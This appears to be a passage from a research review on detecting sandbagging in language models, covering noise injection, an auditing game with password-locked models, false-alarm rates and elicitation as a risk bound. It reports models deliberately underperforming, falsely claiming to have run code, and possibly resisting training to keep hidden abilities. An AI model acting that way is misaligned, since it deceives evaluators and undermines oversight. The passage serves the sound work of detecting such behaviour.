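Tice and colleagues (2025), in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, recovered the full performance of Mistral Large, a model with about 120 billion parameters, by adding random noise to its weights. This method uses no examples, and the noise can't have taught the model anything. Taylor and colleagues got a weaker result with their own sandbagging models. The best score across several noise levels was on average 9% above the normal score on tasks where the models sandbagged, and 4% above on tasks where they didn't. Taking the best of several noisy runs will raise almost any model's score a little, so a small gain alone isn't evidence of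 sandbagging.

### The auditing game

The experiments so far show that researchers can restore an ability they know is hidden. Finding out whether an unfamiliar model is hiding one is harder. Taylor and colleagues, mostly at the UK AI Security Institute, tested detection with a game. One team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged unless given a password. Another team had to identify the sandbagging models without knowing how the first team had made them.

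The second team used prompts, transcripts and internal probes to classify the five models. It got one right and suspected all three honest models. It was then allowed to train the models and got two right. Its main method was to fine-tune a model for many passes on a single correct transcript from a stronger model, then keep the version that scored highest.

This removed sandbagging very well. Cedar, one of the two sandbagging models, underperformed on many tasks, and training it on one demonstration of a task always raised its score above what it reached with its password. The other, Oak, underperformed only on a set of computer security puzzles. The team ran out of time to train Oak on these puzzles, but when the researchers did so after the game, its score rose by about 35 percentage points.

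Oak's password, however, raised its score on the same puzzles by only 13 points. If the password reveals everything Oak was withholding, roughly 22 of the 35 points came from the demonstration either teaching Oak something or eliciting an ability it had never deliberately hidden. So even when a model is sandbagging, its score can jump by much more than it was holding back.

Honest models' scores jumped too. One gained 10 points on expert-level science questions, and another gained 10 on a set of reasoning problems. The largest gains were at noughts and crosses, where most models rose to nearly 100%. The opponent always replied to the same moves in the same way, so one demonstration was enough to teach a model a sequence of moves that would win every game.

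### How often a jump is a false alarm

The game involved too few models to estimate how often honest ones jump, but invented figures show why the rate matters. Let π be the share of models that sandbag, *d* the share of sandbagging models that jump after training, and *f* the share of honest models that do. The chance that a model that jumped was sandbagging is

$$\frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi)f}$$

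Suppose 5% of models sandbag and 90% of those jump. Among 1,000 models, 50 sandbag and 45 of them jump. The other 950 are honest.

| Share of honest models that jump | Honest models that jump | Chance of sandbagging after a jump | Chance of sandbagging after no jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 285 | 14% | 0.7% |
| 10% | 95 | 32% | 0.6% |
| 1% | 9.5 | 83% | 0.5% |

With a 30% false-alarm rate, six out of seven jumps come from honest models. The rate has to be below about 4.7% before a jump is more likely than not to mean sandbagging, and lower still if sandbagging is rarer. If only 1% of models sandbag, there is a 48% chance that a model that jumps was sandbagging, even when only 1% of honest models jump.

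Testing several tasks makes this problem worse. If an honest model's score has an independent 10% chance of jumping on each of five tasks, the chance of at least one jump is 41%.

The absence of a jump lowers the chance of sandbagging from 5% to below 1% in every row. But that result relies on the assumption that training works on 90% of sandbagging models, and nobody has measured that rate for models that sandbag without having been built to do so.

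An evaluator can lower the false-alarm rate by removing ordinary causes of a jump in scores, such as a poor prompt or an unfamiliar answer format, before training begins. Du and colleagues' starting model gained 35 points on grade-school mathematics from worked examples alone, so training it without this step would have produced a large jump that had nothing to do with sandbagging.

### Evidence that an ability was withheld

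A jump in performance after one or two examples is hard to explain as teaching, except on tasks like noughts and crosses, where one example contains the answer. The shape of the learning curve can also help separate elicitation from teaching. Donoway and colleagues report that in elicitation each further example adds less information than the one before, whereas in teaching the information gained per example may rise at first. But they also found that first teaching a model multiplication in a different notation reduced the information it needed for the main task by a factor of 10 to 100. An honest model that had learned a skill in another form would therefore also look as if it had a hidden ability. Needing only a few examples is good evidence that the ability was already there, but it doesn't show why the model wasn't using it.

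Testers can compare a suspect model's gain from training with that of an honest model of the same size and background. If both gain 10 points from the same training, the suspect's gain does not suggest sandbagging. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, made this comparison more sensitive by training only a fraction of the adjustable parameters, usually 3% to 25%. They built five pairs of models that differed only in whether one had a hidden unwanted behaviour, such as leaving out safety warnings. With 5% of the parameters trained, the model with the hidden behaviour showed it more strongly than the other model in every pair. Training all the parameters removed the difference, because both models could then learn the behaviour from scratch.

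The method can also compare behaviours within one model. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes falsely claims to have run code. Training 5% of the adapter's parameters brought out 64% as much of this behaviour as training all of them did. It brought out no angry outbursts or recommendations of hard drugs, which an earlier search had not found in the model. Kane and colleagues studied behaviours that any of their models could produce, so the method may not work as well for abilities. Finding a control is a larger difficulty, because outside the laboratory there is rarely an otherwise identical model that does not sandbag, and a model from another developer may learn at a different speed for unrelated reasons.

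If training on irrelevant text restores a score, the text can't have taught the missing material. Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, tested two methods of unlearning, which tries to remove dangerous knowledge from a model, and found that training on unrelated data almost completely restored the lost performance. But such training can change a model in several ways at once. In *An empirical study of methods for SFTing opaque reasoning*, training restored performance in models whose prompts told them to sandbag, but only because it damaged their ability to follow those prompts. It didn't make them averse to sandbagging, so it might not work on a model that sandbags without being told to.

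Gains on untrained tasks are easiest to interpret when the tasks test unconnected facts, because learning one such fact doesn't help a model guess another. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) retrained models on some of the facts that unlearning was supposed to have removed, then tested them on others that couldn't be guessed from the first group. Accuracy on the second group returned to 88% of its level before unlearning, so the models must still have stored those facts.

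Skills are less clear-cut, because practice at one can legitimately improve another. In the auditing game, training Cedar on one science question raised its score by 17 points on the security puzzles and by 41 at noughts and crosses. But an honest model gained 10 points on reasoning problems from a single programming example, as much as it gained from a single reasoning example. Oak gained nothing on the security puzzles from training on other tasks. An honest model can therefore improve on tasks it wasn't trained on, and a model that sandbags on only one task may show no such improvement.

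These kinds of evidence are more useful together, but an evaluator shouldn't treat them as independent. An honest model could both respond to very few examples and improve on related tasks simply because its skill was poorly elicited.

### When elicitation puts a bound on risk

Often the evaluator doesn't need to know whether a model was sandbagging. If the goal is to learn how dangerous the model could be, it may be enough to train it on the dangerous task and use the higher score. Taylor and colleagues recommend something close to this for now, because their training was much more reliable at removing sandbagging than at detecting it.

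Mistaking teaching for elicitation is safer when a test is meant to set an upper limit on a model's ability than when it is meant to detect sandbagging. A score that includes some newly taught ability overstates what the untrained model can do, so it still works as an upper limit. But an accusation of sandbagging based on the same score could be entirely wrong, because the model may have lacked the ability before training.

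Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* gives three conditions for the limit to hold. A model that would underperform on the test must also underperform on the training tasks, the training must penalise that underperformance, and the penalty must remove it. If any condition fails, the score after training may still be too low.

The first condition conflicts with the wish to avoid teaching. Suppose the test is whether a model will misbehave when it sees the year 2024 in a prompt. Redwood Research suggests that even GPT-2, a very weak model from 2019, could probably learn to do that, so training directly on the test would make almost any model look dangerous. Training on different tasks avoids this problem but can miss a model that sandbags only on the test. For example, an evaluator might train a model on five of ten dangerous tasks, chosen at random, and test it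 on the other five. If the model sandbags on only one of the ten, there is a 50% chance that the training leaves that task out.

How much an evaluator should teach the model during a test depends on who will have the model. If the developer keeps the weights private and doesn't offer fine-tuning, an ability that takes thousands of examples to create is not part of the immediate risk. If the developer publishes the weights, anyone can supply those examples, and it hardly matters whether the ability was hidden or absent, so the evaluator should train the model at least as well as a capable outsider could. Training methods improve, so a limit measured today may be too low in a year. A developer that has kept the weights private can repeat the test and respond, but a developer can't withdraw published weights that other people have already copied.

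### When training misses an ability

The opposite mistake is to conclude from a flat score that the model lacks the ability. Training failed to elicit the ability in several of the experiments above: reinforcement learning that started from very poor answers, demonstrations from a model that was too weak, and training on tasks other than the one Oak was sandbagging on. In each case the researchers knew the ability was there because they had the password.

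Even skilled human demonstrations can be a poor guide, because the best approach for a model may differ from the best one for a person. Redwood Research gives the example of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks on which AI agents checked their scores about eight times as often as people did. An agent trained to imitate people might do worse than one that works in its own way. Some abilities may also be hard to elicit through any training. For example, a model might be able to learn from a month of experience within a single task, even though no training run could include tasks that long.

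A rare failure can also survive training. If a model underperforms on one training example in 1,000, correcting this barely changes the average loss, but that example may be the one that matters for safety. A model that could interfere with its own training might also preserve its sandbagging, although Redwood Research thinks this would take highly advanced abilities and worries more about ordinary failures, such as having too few demonstrations.

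Tests on deliberately locked models can't rule out these failures. Greenblatt and colleagues found that small models trained with a lock from the start needed two to four times as many demonstrations to unlock as models that received the lock later, so how the underperformance arose matters. Models that come to sandbag in some other way might be even harder to unlock. Evaluators also know a locked model's ceiling, because they can measure its score with the password. When an ordinary model's score levels off during training, they have no equivalent score to show how much capability, if any, remains hidden.
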